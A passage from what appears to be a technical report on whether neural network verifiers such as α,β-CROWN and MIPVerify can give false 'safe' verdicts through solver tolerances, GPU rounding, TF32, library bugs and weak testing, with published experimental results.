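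The 2021 result is partly out of date, since its experiments used solver releases from around 2020 and Gurobi had reached version 13.0.1 by January 2026. α,β-CROWN does most of its bounding outside a MILP solver. Zombori and colleagues proposed defending against their own example by adding a very small perturbation to the weights, and other researchers have since built SoundnessBench, a benchmark for testing whether verifiers give correct verdicts. But double-precision arithmetic has not changed, so a newer solver release alone is no reason to think the problem has gone.

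The experiment shows that a complete verifier can fail every time once the numbers exceed the precision of its arithmetic. It doesn't indicate how often MIPVerify would be wrong on an ordinary classifier, because such large weights are highly unusual in trained networks.

### Tests of Gurobi in 2026

More recent evidence shows that Gurobi can still give false "infeasible" answers. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (Casablanca, Sidaway et al., 2026) used a family of linear programs from the theory of orthogonal arrays, which are used to design experiments. All the problems have solutions, but their dense constraints and huge coefficients make them hard for floating-point solvers. Gurobi 12.0.3 declared every instance infeasible.

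Delpi, a solver built by Casablanca and colleagues, raises its precision when necessary and checks each result in exact arithmetic. It found optimal solutions to 69 instances. HiGHS couldn't handle the coefficients, and GLPK in its exact mode didn't finish any instance within six hours.

These problems have no integer variables, so neither the integrality tolerance nor branch and bound can explain Gurobi's errors. Casablanca and colleagues chose them because standard solvers often fail on them, and they are far more extreme than a typical network encoding. The results prove that a recent version of Gurobi can make the dangerous kind of error, but give little evidence of how often it does so on normal verification problems.

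Tsao and Talbot also tested Gurobi 12.0.3, but found something much milder. They compared it with IBEX, a solver that uses directed rounding and returns small boxes, each guaranteed to contain a true solution. The test problem was a system of six equations in six unknown angles, full of sines and cosines. IBEX returned 16 boxes. Three of the six values in Gurobi's solution lay outside the closest box:

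| Angle | Gurobi's value | Nearest edge of IBEX's box | Distance outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t_2$ | 2.528671886043263 | 2.528671886043252 | $1.1\times10^{-14}$ |
| $t_3$ | 2.200031289188270 | 2.200031289188303 | $3.3\times10^{-14}$ |
| $t_4$ | 2.463425269084723 | 2.463425269084708 | $1.5\times10^{-14}$ |

Tsao and Talbot correctly conclude that Gurobi can't guarantee numerically sound solutions, and Gurobi's documentation includes no guarantee of exact ones. In their example, Gurobi found a slightly inexact solution, with differences tens of millions of times smaller than its default constraint tolerance. It did not make the error that would produce a false safe verdict, which is reporting that a solvable problem has no solution. The problem is also nonlinear, unlike the standard encoding of a ReLU network.

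Their tests on neural networks are more relevant and more favorable to MILP solvers. NeuralSAT, which used a MILP solver for its linear reasoning, correctly settled eight of the nine instances even without attacks. Six of the eight had counterexamples, and it found all six. On the ninth it stopped with "Unknown MIP solver error", which can't be mistaken for a proof. Nine instances are too few to estimate an error rate.

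### Bugs in the solver's own code

Even a solver with sensible tolerances can contain programming errors. The best public evidence concerns SCIP, an open-source MILP solver that grew from about 704,000 lines of code to just over a million in ten years. *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) describes a tool that takes a problem on which a solver fails and simplifies it piece by piece, keeping each change only if the failure remains. The tool helped developers with 24 of the 51 documented MILP-related bugs they fixed in SCIP releases 8.0.1 to 8.1.1.

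In one case, SCIP declared a solution with a value of 23,706 optimal when the true minimum was 11,460. A component that adds extra constraints was correct only if no solution could be better than the point it received. This condition did not hold for points supplied by another component, so the new constraint could cut off the true optimum. A verifier checking that an output stays above 20,000 would have wrongly reported the network safe, even with a small safety margin.

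The error occurred only with certain non-default settings, which is a good reason to qualify a solver with its exact settings. MIP-DD took 48 minutes to reduce the problem from 3,117 variables to seven, and the developers could then follow the calculation by hand.

Another bug, in a presolve routine, had gone unfixed for more than three years. The routine should have used each variable's own upper limit to calculate the largest value that part of a constraint could take, but it used the first variable's limit for all of them and got 153,600 instead of 313,600. In a verifier, an underestimated maximum can hide a real counterexample, as the limit of 1.9 did in the two-input network. This bug caused a wrong answer with SCIP's "aggressive" presolve settings, but not with the defaults.

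Some cases are hard to classify as either bugs or limits of floating-point arithmetic. In one, SCIP's presolve library divided a discrepancy of about $-2\times10^{-13}$ by a tiny coefficient and got an upper limit of roughly −0.000012 for an integer variable. It rounded this down to −1, below the variable's lower limit, and reported the problem infeasible. Hoen and colleagues treated this as an error because a solution existed within the tolerance. The answer was technically correct, since the problem had no exact solution. But a verifier's own rounding could easily introduce a discrepancy of that size, and presolve would then have removed a real counterexample.

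SCIP made the opposite error with a constraint equivalent to $20{,}000{,}007x\ge1.198$, where $x$ must be 0 or 1, so only 1 is valid. It divided by the large coefficient, got $x\ge0.00000006$, and dropped the constraint because this limit was smaller than its tolerance. It could then choose $x=0$, which violates the original constraint by 1.198 and would cause a false alarm in a verifier.

The total of 51 covers all kinds of MILP-related failures, not just wrong "infeasible" answers, so it isn't a rate of false safe verdicts. It may also undercount wrong "infeasible" answers, since users seldom question a result they expected. SCIP's record doesn't show whether Gurobi's rate is higher or lower.

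### Solvers that use a GPU

MILP solvers and GPUs used to be largely separate parts of a verifier's software, but this is changing. Gurobi (2025) announced that version 13.0 added a GPU-accelerated method called PDHG (primal-dual hybrid gradient). The simplex method moves between corners of the feasible region, solving systems of equations along the way. PDHG instead improves an approximate solution through repeated matrix-vector products, which suit a GPU.

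Gurobi offers PDHG for linear programs and for the first relaxation of a MILP, in which the integer variables may take fractional values. The default for that relaxation is normally a simplex method, so upgrading Gurobi shouldn't by itself move MIPVerify's proofs to a GPU. A developer who selects PDHG would add GPU code to the software that the verdict depends on.

*PDLP* (2025), which describes Google's CPU-based solver built on the same method, shows why infeasibility needs particular care. PDLP periodically checks whether its intermediate results form an approximate certificate of infeasibility. An exact certificate combines the constraints into a contradiction such as $0\le-1$. An approximate one might produce

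$$-10^{-9}x\le-1,$$

which is no contradiction at all if $x$ can be as large as $10^9$. If bound propagation has correctly shown that $x$ is at most 100, the left side can't fall below $-10^{-7}$, and the contradiction is real. Tight, correct limits on the neurons therefore help here too.

The full PDLP algorithm has no convergence proof, and the theory behind its infeasibility test doesn't cover the restarts it uses for speed. Gurobi's implementation of PDHG may differ. But Gurobi provides infeasibility proofs for linear programs only when it has a simplex basis, from the simplex method or from an optional final stage called crossover. If PDHG reports "infeasible" and Gurobi has no simplex basis, the verifier has no proof from Gurobi to check.

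## How PyTorch, CUDA and the GPU can produce a wrong bound

A GPU-based verifier can wrongly report that a network is safe if an upper bound is too low or a lower bound is too high. Rounding, reduced-precision settings, a different algorithm or a bug can shift a bound in either direction.

### Rounding to the nearest number

Suppose an output must stay above 3.5, but its true minimum is 3. The verifier calculates the lower limit in single precision as

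$$16{,}777{,}216 + 3 - 16{,}777{,}216.$$

Just above 16,777,216 ($2^{24}$), single precision can store only even numbers. The sum 16,777,219 falls halfway between two of them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 16,777,220. The subtraction then leaves 4, so the verifier reports "safe". Rounding down would have given 2, a loose but correct lower limit.

Since PyTorch has no directed rounding, a careful developer would have to widen each interval by hand. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, report that auto_LiRPA, α,β-CROWN's bounding library, ignores numerical errors completely. MN-BaB, another PyTorch-based verifier, adds a small constant in some places.

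Rounding in one single-precision operation normally changes the result by at most about six parts in 100 million, so only narrow margins are at risk. Branch and bound produces many narrow margins because it stops splitting a case as soon as the computed bound clears the threshold. The bounds are usually looser than the true extremes, and this slack often happens to absorb a small rounding error. But nobody has measured the slack for a given proof, and it shrinks as the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases.

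### Reduced precision and TF32

Recent NVIDIA GPUs can multiply single-precision numbers faster by using TensorFloat-32 (TF32), which keeps 10 bits of each input's fraction instead of 23 and then adds the products in single precision. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring TF32 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so a weight of 1.0004 is rounded to 1. If that weight multiplies a neuron's output that can reach 1,000, the computed upper bound on the product is 1,000 instead of 1,000.4, and the more precise addition can't recover the missing 0.4.

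PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* (2017), which its developers updated in December 2025, gives an example of the cost. It multiplies two random matrices of 10,240 by 10,240 on an A100 GPU and compares the results with double precision:

| Setting | Time | Largest error | Error relative to the average size of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 0.016 s | 0.1747 | 0.22% |
| Single precision | 0.11 s | 0.0031 | 0.0039% |

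TF32 was about seven times faster, and its largest error was 56 times as large. These errors were measured on one random example, so a verifier can't use them as guaranteed limits on the error for its own matrices.

PyTorch 1.7 to 1.11 allowed TF32 for matrix products by default, and version 1.12 made it opt-in. *PyTorch and TensorFloat32*, a proposal on the developers' forum, argued for this change partly on the grounds that users find problems easier to diagnose when they have switched a mode on themselves. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), TF32 is now off by default for matrix products but on for convolutions. A verifier that relied on the defaults would therefore use full single precision for an ACAS Xu network, which has only fully connected layers, but could use TF32 for a convolutional image classifier.

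α,β-CROWN avoids this. Its main program switches TF32 off for both kinds of operation, and a comment in the code explains that the precision is too low for verification. A project that calls auto_LiRPA from its own program should do the same. It should also check the setting in its exact PyTorch version. PyTorch 2.9 brought in new precision controls, the older flags are due for removal, and PyTorch doesn't support mixing the two. Reading the new settings may not be enough. In *Influence of `torch.backends.cudnn.fp32_precision`*, a user on PyTorch's forum finds that the setting for cuDNN prints "none" by default, which is neither of the two documented modes. Environment variables on the workstation can also change the TF32 settings, as MONAI's *Precision and Accelerating*, a guide for users of a medical-imaging library, warns.

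A commercial interface can make these details harder to see. MATLAB has been able to run α,β-CROWN since release R2026a. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions* lists dozens of settings for it, including the random seed and the batch size, but none for numerical precision.

Unusually, AMD's MI300 GPUs round down as they add in TF32 mode, which gives results a small negative bias. Sound verification requires rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so this bias makes upper bounds too low. Lower bounds can still be too high because TF32 also reduces the precision of the inputs.

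### Merged layers and automatic choice of algorithm

Verifiers and machine-learning libraries both rewrite formulas to save time, and the new version may round differently.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, point out that verifiers typically merge a ReLU neuron with the next layer once they have proved that it is always active. Take a network with

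$$h_1=\max(0,\,16{,}777{,}216\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,16{,}777{,}216\,x_1),\qquad y=h_1-h_2.$$

If both inputs are positive, both neurons are active and the network simplifies to $y=x_2$. At the input $(1,1)$ this merged formula gives 1, but the original network, running in single precision, rounds $h_1$ to 16,777,216 and outputs 0. A proof that $y$ is at least 0.5 at this input would therefore hold for the merged formula but not for the running program. Libraries also merge layers when they run a network, for example a convolution with the normalization step after it, so the deployed program may not match the original formula either.

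Convolutions offer more ways to go wrong because cuDNN has several algorithms for them. One is Winograd's method, which replaces some multiplications with cheaper additions. For inputs $x_1,\dots,x_4$ and a filter $g_1,g_2,g_3$, the direct formula for the first output is $x_1g_1+x_2g_2+x_3g_3$. Winograd's method instead adds three products:

$$(x_1-x_3)g_1+\frac{(x_2+x_3)(g_1+g_2+g_3)}{2}+\frac{(x_3-x_2)(g_1-g_2+g_3)}{2}.$$

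The saving comes from partly sharing the last two products with the neighbouring output. Those two products also introduce an extra $x_3g_1$, which the first product has to cancel. With $g=(1,0,0)$, $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ and $x_3=100{,}000{,}000$, the correct output is 1. In single precision, the first product rounds to −100,000,000, the others are 50,000,000 each, and the sum is 0. An upper bound computed this way would be too low by 1.

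The user may not know which method ran. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study by Schlögl and colleagues in which the method used on a GPU could switch between a plain loop, matrix multiplication, Winograd's method and one based on Fourier transforms. PyTorch has settings to keep the method fixed, but the ONNX runtime, a common program for running exported networks, does not.

Batching has a similar effect. PyTorch doesn't guarantee that multiplying a batch of matrices gives exactly the same results as multiplying each pair separately. α,β-CROWN computes bounds for many cases at once, so the bound for one case may depend slightly on how many others are in its batch.

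Turning on deterministic algorithms, which α,β-CROWN leaves off by default, would make a run easier to repeat. It wouldn't make the bounds correct, because a deterministic algorithm with an error of 0.001 in the unsafe direction repeats that error on every run.

For networks with smooth activation functions, a verifier that evaluates these functions at the ends of an interval would also have to allow for the math library's inaccuracy.

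### Overflow

Single precision can't store numbers above about $3.4\times10^{38}$, and larger results become infinity. An intermediate step can overflow even if the final answer would fit. PyTorch's documentation gives the example of a vector with two entries of $10^{20}$. Its Euclidean norm is about $1.4\times10^{20}$, but the single-precision calculation squares the entries first and returns infinity.

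An infinite upper limit proves nothing, so it is harmless until the verifier uses it in the next layer. There, the verifier splits the weights into positive and negative parts, which puts zeros in both matrices, and zero times infinity gives NaN, the floating-point code for "not a number". Every ordinary size comparison with NaN is false, so code that returns "unknown" when the upper limit exceeds the threshold and "safe" otherwise will return "safe" for NaN. The code should instead return "safe" only when the limit is at or below the threshold.

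Weights large enough to cause overflow are rare in trained networks, but NaN can appear for other reasons. Jia and Rinard note that MIPVerify had returned NaN results on pruned networks, which have some of their connections removed. Testing for NaN takes little computation, so a verifier should check every bound.

### Bugs, faulty chips and tampered packages

The errors described so far occur in software that works as intended. A bug can cause a much larger error, but it affects a verdict only if it shifts a bound in the unsafe direction without crashing the program.

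The most likely causes of a wrong bound are faults in matrix products and convolutions, because nearly every bound depends on them. NVIDIA's release notes for CUDA regularly list corrections to cuBLAS routines that returned wrong results for particular matrix shapes or settings. Bound propagation may use shapes that are uncommon in ordinary machine learning, so a library's heavy use elsewhere is only partly reassuring. PyTorch's compiler adds another risk because it generates new GPU code for combinations of operations that perhaps nobody has tested together. A project can remove that risk by leaving the compiler off.

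PyTorch can also return wrong answers without any bug. According to its documentation, its routines for solving linear systems may silently return incorrect results if a matrix is close to having no inverse. Plain bound propagation through a ReLU network doesn't solve linear systems, so this could affect a verdict only if the verifier uses those routines elsewhere.

A GPU can also compute a wrong result without reporting an error. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs and, over 54 days, attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions to this kind of silent data corruption. That is roughly one per 400 years of running a single GPU, counting only the corruption Meta noticed. Such an error is therefore unlikely during a proof that takes a few hours on one healthy GPU, and most errors would not make the verifier report a violated property as "safe". A GPU with a permanent defect is more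 worrying, because it could repeat the same wrong calculation in every proof.

An attacker with no interest in verification can still tamper with software that a verifier depends on. Between 25 and 30 December 2022, people who installed the nightly build of PyTorch for Linux through pip could receive a malicious package called torchtriton. A genuine PyTorch dependency had the same name, and pip installed the attacker's copy from the public package index instead. The malicious package collected files and system information from the user's machine. It didn't alter any arithmetic, so it wouldn't have changed a verdict, but code with that access could have replaced PyTorch's matrix routines or the line that prints "safe". Stable releases were unaffected, which is a good reason to use them.

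A security flaw made public in 2025 also lets attackers run their own code when a user loads a malicious model file in PyTorch 2.5.1 or earlier, even with the setting meant to prevent this. PyTorch 2.6 fixed it. The flaw could plausibly affect a verdict if a supplier sent a network in PyTorch's own format and the applicant checked it with an old installation. α,β-CROWN's bounding library accepts any PyTorch version from 2.0, so an installation that meets its stated requirements can still have the flaw.

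### The real-number model and the network as executed

Even a perfect bound can be a bound on the wrong thing. Suppose that a verifier has to prove that an output never falls below zero on a region $D$. For the real-number model $f$, this means

$$\forall x\in D:\; f(x)\ge 0.$$

Szász and colleagues define a different problem for the network as executed. Let $X$ be the inputs that the machine can store, and let $r(x)$ be the set of results that it might produce for input $x$. The set can have several members because a parallel program may add numbers in a different order each time. The property is now

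$$\forall x\in D\cap X,\;\forall z\in r(x):\; z\ge 0.$$

Neither statement implies the other. The real-number model might violate the property only at an input the machine can't store, and the executed network could still be safe. Or the model might be safe everywhere, but rounding pushes an executed output below zero.

Even with directed rounding, interval arithmetic can miss the value a machine computes if the machine adds the terms in a different order. In single precision, adding $1+1+16{,}777{,}216$ from left to right is exact at every step, so interval arithmetic returns 16,777,218 as both the lower and upper bound. A machine that starts with the large number rounds away each 1 and outputs 16,777,216, which lies outside the interval even though the interval contains the true sum.

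Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic covers the executed result if it does the additions in the same order and number format as the execution. If the order is unknown or changes, the verifier would need to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find it, and Szász and colleagues suspect the general problem is NP-hard. The ONNX file doesn't record the order of operations. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation describes convolution in a single sentence with no formula.

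A project can narrow the gap by deploying the network as fixed, single-threaded code, so that the verifier has to account for only one order of summation. It can also use integers, which give the same sum in any order as long as nothing overflows. Many deployed networks already use 8-bit integers to save memory, but mainstream verifiers such as α,β-CROWN and Marabou work with real-valued types and would need a different encoding.

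Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get a similar benefit from floating-point hardware. If every neuron value is a multiple of $s_0$ and every weight is a multiple of $s_1$, the exact result of a layer is a multiple of $s_0s_1$. If the computed result is off by at most $E$, and $s_0s_1>2E$, rounding it to the nearest multiple of $s_0s_1$ recovers the exact result. A rough bound $E$ is enough, but the developer has to train a network that works well with its values and weights restricted in this way.

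A simpler idea is to require a safety margin, such as an output above 0.01 instead of 0. Jia and Rinard reject this as a guarantee, partly because an attacker who controls the weights can scale the scores, and the errors with them. Their objection applies to a guessed margin, but a margin is enough if the project has proved that its deployed program can't differ from the real-number model by more than that amount.

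### Images that MIPVerify proved robust and PyTorch misclassified

Jia and Rinard were the first to exploit this gap systematically. They trained small networks on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR10, and took 32 images from each that MIPVerify had proved robust. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then searched for a nearby image that PyTorch would misclassify. They repeated the search for five ways of running the convolutions:

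| How PyTorch ran the convolutions | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default method | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN's matrix-based method | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, cuDNN's Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

In total they succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd's method was by far the worst, but the other two GPU methods did better than either CPU method, so the choice of algorithm evidently mattered more than the choice of processor.

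Unlike Zombori and colleagues' networks, these had ordinary trained weights, but Jia and Rinard placed the images right at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove. The search always worked when the correct class led by less than about 0.0000008 at the starting point, and the largest lead it overcame was 0.00032. So 82 in 320 measures what an attacker who can choose the image might achieve, not the error rate for normal inputs.

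The same images didn't produce a false proof in CROWN, the bound-propagation method from which α,β-CROWN developed. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove robustness for images so close to being non-robust. Jia and Rinard could get a false proof from CROWN only by also designing the network. This fits the idea that slack in the bounds gives some protection, but α,β-CROWN probably has less slack because it tightens CROWN's bounds and splits cases.

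### Ten verifier configurations and no reliable one

Szász and colleagues tested whether newer verifiers had solved the problem. They added hidden behaviour to a trained MNIST classifier so that it would misclassify almost every image on some machines and work normally on others, depending on the number format or the order of additions.

The effect on a running network was dramatic. For one of the networks that depended on order, they measured accuracy with two libraries, PyTorch and the Julia library Flux, and with batches of one or ten images:

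| Library and processor | Accuracy, 1 image at a time | Accuracy, 10 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Changing the batch size made a working classifier useless, even on the same GPU with the same version of PyTorch. Testing it in batches of ten would not have revealed the problem.

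They then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, four analyses from ERAN, and four configurations of α,β-CROWN that differed in method, precision or processor. A verifier that accounted for every possible machine should have proved none of the images robust.

| What triggers the hidden behaviour | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|
| Number format | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy version | 10 of 10 |
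| Order of additions, harder version | 4 of 10, all from ERAN |
| Order of additions, hardest version | 0 of 10 |

The configurations that missed the behaviour typically verified 94 to 97 of the 100 images as robust, about the same as for the unmodified network. ERAN's success on the harder version may reflect its wider intervals, but Szász and colleagues consider it luck, since their proofs show that ERAN's method can't guarantee success. Double precision didn't help α,β-CROWN, which gave wrong results for the same networks on the CPU as on the GPU.

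None of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried triggered the hardest version of the attack, so a verifier that missed it was wrong only about other machines that might exist. A project that deploys on one known machine could reasonably ignore that failure. The number-format result is harder to dismiss because real machines run networks in both single and double precision. The hidden behaviour also required very large weights, which Szász and colleagues admit are easy to spot, though they suggest ways to disguise them. Like the earlier attacks, this one does not establish an error rate for ordinary networks.

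### Using the same library for the verifier and the network

Running the deployed network in PyTorch as well closes only part of the gap, by helping with counterexamples. If the verifier's attack routine finds an input that PyTorch misclassifies, the deployed network will probably misclassify it too. In Szász and colleagues' experiment, MIPVerify and MN-BaB detected the easy version partly because their own calculations triggered the hidden behaviour.

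It also avoids mismatched defaults. *tf.config.experimental.enable_tensor_float_32_execution* states that TensorFlow enables TF32 by default on recent NVIDIA GPUs, for both matrix products and convolutions. If a project verified a network with α,β-CROWN in full single precision and then deployed it in TensorFlow without changing that setting, the proof would not cover rounding errors that could be dozens of times larger than the verifier's own.

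A verifier can use the same library as the network and still perform a different calculation. For example, a neuron might have weights 16,777,216, −16,777,216 and 1, with every input exactly 1. The network adds the products from left to right and outputs 1. Bound propagation computes an upper bound by adding the positive weights first. In single precision, $16{,}777{,}216+1$ rounds to 16,777,216, and adding the negative weight gives 0. The computed upper bound is therefore below the network's output, even if both programs use the same PyTorch version on the same GPU.

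A shared library can also hide a bug. Suppose a faulty convolution routine ignores one filter weight. The verifier would then compute bounds for a network without that weight, and the attack routine and any tests run in PyTorch would not reveal the error because they would share it. If the deployed network used the same faulty routine, the verdict might happen to be correct for the network as executed. An update that corrected the routine would then change what the deployed network computes, and the old proof would no longer apply.

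On an aircraft, the network will probably run as compiled code on an embedded processor rather than in PyTorch, with a different order of additions and perhaps a different number format. This makes some shared bugs less likely, but the project needs separate evidence that the compiled network stays close enough to the model the verifier analyzed.

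## Whether testing or a second solver would reveal these errors

Whole-tool qualification assumes that tests of the installed verifier would expose a faulty component. A few tests would expose a library that got every convolution wrong. But most of the errors in the last two sections appear only for particular combinations of numbers, and a test suite may contain none of those combinations.

### What a clean test record shows

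Suppose a verifier gives a false safe verdict on a fraction $p$ of the false properties it receives. Its chance of making no mistake in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With no wrong answers in 100 tests, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3%. To lower that limit to one in a million, an applicant would need about three million tests with no wrong answers. At five minutes each, these would take one machine 28 years.

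Only false properties can test for false safe verdicts, since "safe" is the correct answer for a true property. VNN-COMP's SAT-ReLU benchmark has 100 instances with known answers, 50 of which have counterexamples. α,β-CROWN answered all 100 correctly, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). With no errors on the 50 false properties, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of false safe verdicts for such properties is about 6%.

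The share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong would be lower than $p$, because most properties engineers submit are presumably true. If one property in ten is false, $p$ is 3%, and the verifier proves every true property, then about one "safe" verdict in 300 is wrong.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the project's problems. Competition results fit neither assumption well. α,β-CROWN correctly reported 1,182 counterexamples in the main track, but 662 came from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers, and those add little evidence that it can be trusted on a flight controller. An applicant following DO-330 would choose tests closer to the project's own networks, but even those aren't a random sample of the problems the verifier will face.

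Random tests can also miss many errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write many versions of a missile-interception program from one specification. They kept the 48 versions that passed 200 random tests, then ran each on a million more inputs. Twenty-one of the 48 failed at least once. The worst failed on 10,469 inputs, or about 1%, and a program with that failure rate has a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests. The other 20 failed on at most 1,000 inputs each, so each had at least an 80% chance of passing.

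### How a counterexample search hides a faulty proof engine

Testing can expose a false safe verdict only on properties that are false. A verifier's attack routine finds counterexamples to many of these, so its proof engine is never needed to decide them.

The SAT-ReLU results show that a good score can reveal little about a verifier. In 2026, two verifiers from Vanderbilt University, NNV and n2v, found all 50 counterexamples and proved none of the 50 true properties. Timings from the previous year also suggest that attacks found many of the counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that one verifier typically took about 9 seconds on instances with counterexamples and 16 or 17 seconds on the others.

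Tsao and Talbot switched the attacks off when they reran nine of the 2025 instances. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT's GPU version timed out on the six larger ones. Their answers on the three small ones were:

| Instance | Correct answer | α,β-CROWN, CPU | α,β-CROWN, GPU | PyRAT, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Small 2 | Safe | Unknown | Unknown | Safe |
| Small 3 | Unsafe | Safe | Unknown | Safe |

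α,β-CROWN thus gave three definite answers in the whole experiment, all of them wrong. PyRAT answered "safe" each time and was right once.

The sample is tiny, and the false safe verdicts all concern the same two problems. The rerun also left out the MILP solver that α,β-CROWN had used in the competition. That solver might have given the right answers without any attack, as NeuralSAT's did, so the experiment doesn't show that the attacks alone had concealed a fault. It does show that a clean competition record doesn't rule out faults in α,β-CROWN's default proof engine.

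The design of SAT-ReLU supports Tsao and Talbot's view that rounding caused the errors. Each instance encodes a logical formula whose variables are true or false. The network's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, but its second output, $y_2$, is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample must have $y_2\le0$. With one input, a function that behaves this way is

$$y_2=x-\max(0,\,2x-1),$$

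which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A counterexample therefore meets the condition on $y_2$ with nothing to spare, and a lower bound that is too high by 0.0000001 is enough to rule it out.

An ordinary programming mistake, such as accepting a lower bound of exactly 0 as proof that $y_2$ is always positive, could also produce a false safe verdict, even in exact arithmetic. α,β-CROWN can also run in 64-bit arithmetic, so repeating the two instances that way would be an easy first test of whether rounding or a programming mistake was the cause.

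Results for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier in the 2026 competition, suggest the problem may be wider. It runs an attack and then auto_LiRPA's bound propagation, with no MILP solver and no branching. Ladner and colleagues count 14 of its 100 SAT-ReLU results as incorrect. That count doesn't separate false safe verdicts from invalid counterexamples, so the same fault may or may not be the cause.

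### Counterexamples that attacks can't find

Most competition benchmarks have no known answers. If verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample, and otherwise the "safe" verdict stands. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample doesn't count against a verifier that answered "safe" if it violates the property only when the organizers allow an error of 0.0001 in the outputs. This is reasonable for a competition, but it makes small rounding errors among the least likely to lose a verifier points.

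A program can do well under these rules without proving anything. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples a network's outputs, searches near the most extreme ones, and reports "safe" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. In 2026 it received credit for 204 of its "safe" verdicts, including 115 on ACAS Xu networks, and had only two results marked incorrect.

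Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a more demanding test, *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain planted inputs but resist attacks everywhere else, and kept the 206 planted counterexamples that strong attacks couldn't find. A verifier usually has to use its proof engine on these problems, and any "safe" verdict on them is wrong.

The benchmark exposed false safe verdicts from α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the cause was a mistake in auto_LiRPA, which both use. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of an image with its average. auto_LiRPA treated the distance between windows as equal to their width, and silently computed wrong bounds when it wasn't. On one network, both verifiers declared all nine unsafe instances safe when they branched on neurons. The developers have since fixed the mistake.

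In 2023, Marabou claimed to have proved every instance of a competition benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. No participant had found a counterexample on that benchmark, and the organizers later traced Marabou's result to its use of an external solver. Marabou also gave false safe verdicts on 19 of 20 instances using Zhou and colleagues' own vision transformers. Its developers suspect its interaction with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine but haven't found the exact cause.

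These results support whole-tool testing to a degree, since a well-designed test can expose a fault in a component. But the faults were large, and smaller ones could easily have gone undetected. Zhou and colleagues planted bugs in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to measure how large a fault must be before testing reveals it. One bug narrowed the input region and all the intermediate bounds by a fixed fraction. On four networks, it caused no false safe verdict until the fraction reached 26–50%, depending on the network and verifier. Another bug randomly discarded some of the new cases at each step of branch and bound, and was not detected until it discarded 38–45% of them.

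The likely reason is that the bounds were so loose that the verifiers still couldn't complete a proof within the 100-second limit. A rounding error in the seventh digit is millions of times smaller than a 26% cut, so a good result on these tests provides almost no evidence about rounding.

Checking individual bounds can be more sensitive than checking verdicts. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the values with its computed bounds. Any value outside them reveals a fault, even if nobody knows whether the property is true. A wrong bound can still go undetected if the samples don't produce values close to the extremes.

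### Exchanging one component

Another way to look for a faulty component is to replace it, keep the rest of the verifier, and repeat the proof. The project would accept "safe" only if both runs returned it. How well this check works depends on how often both runs would make the same mistake.

Suppose each of two solvers wrongly returns "safe" for one in 1,000 false properties. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one in a million. If a tenth of each solver's errors have a cause that affects both, the figure rises to about one in 10,000. This is called common-cause failure, where components fail together because they share code, a method or a faulty input.

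Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) identifies a 1986 study by Knight and Leveson as the first large-scale experiment on whether such programs fail independently. The programs did not, and Ron and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the study with coding agents. At least two of their 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. Many of the programs had the same geometric error, using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

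Even so, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Redundancy can therefore help even when the programs' failures are not independent, but multiplying their individual error rates does not then give the rate at which they fail together.

For a neural network verifier, the three practical exchanges would catch different faults:

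| Exchange | Faults it could expose | Faults it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| From Gurobi to another MILP solver | A bug in Gurobi's presolve or search; a borderline answer that depends on how Gurobi applies its tolerances | A wrong neuron limit in the encoding; a verifier that reads the wrong number from the solver; loss of precision common to 64-bit solvers |
| From GPU to CPU | A bug in cuBLAS, cuDNN or the driver; a silent defect in the GPU; TF32 left on | A mistake in auto_LiRPA's formulas; unsafe rounding that both processors share |
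| From 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic | Most ordinary rounding errors; overflow; a bug in a 32-bit routine | A wrong formula; rounding errors when numbers differ by more than about 16 digits |

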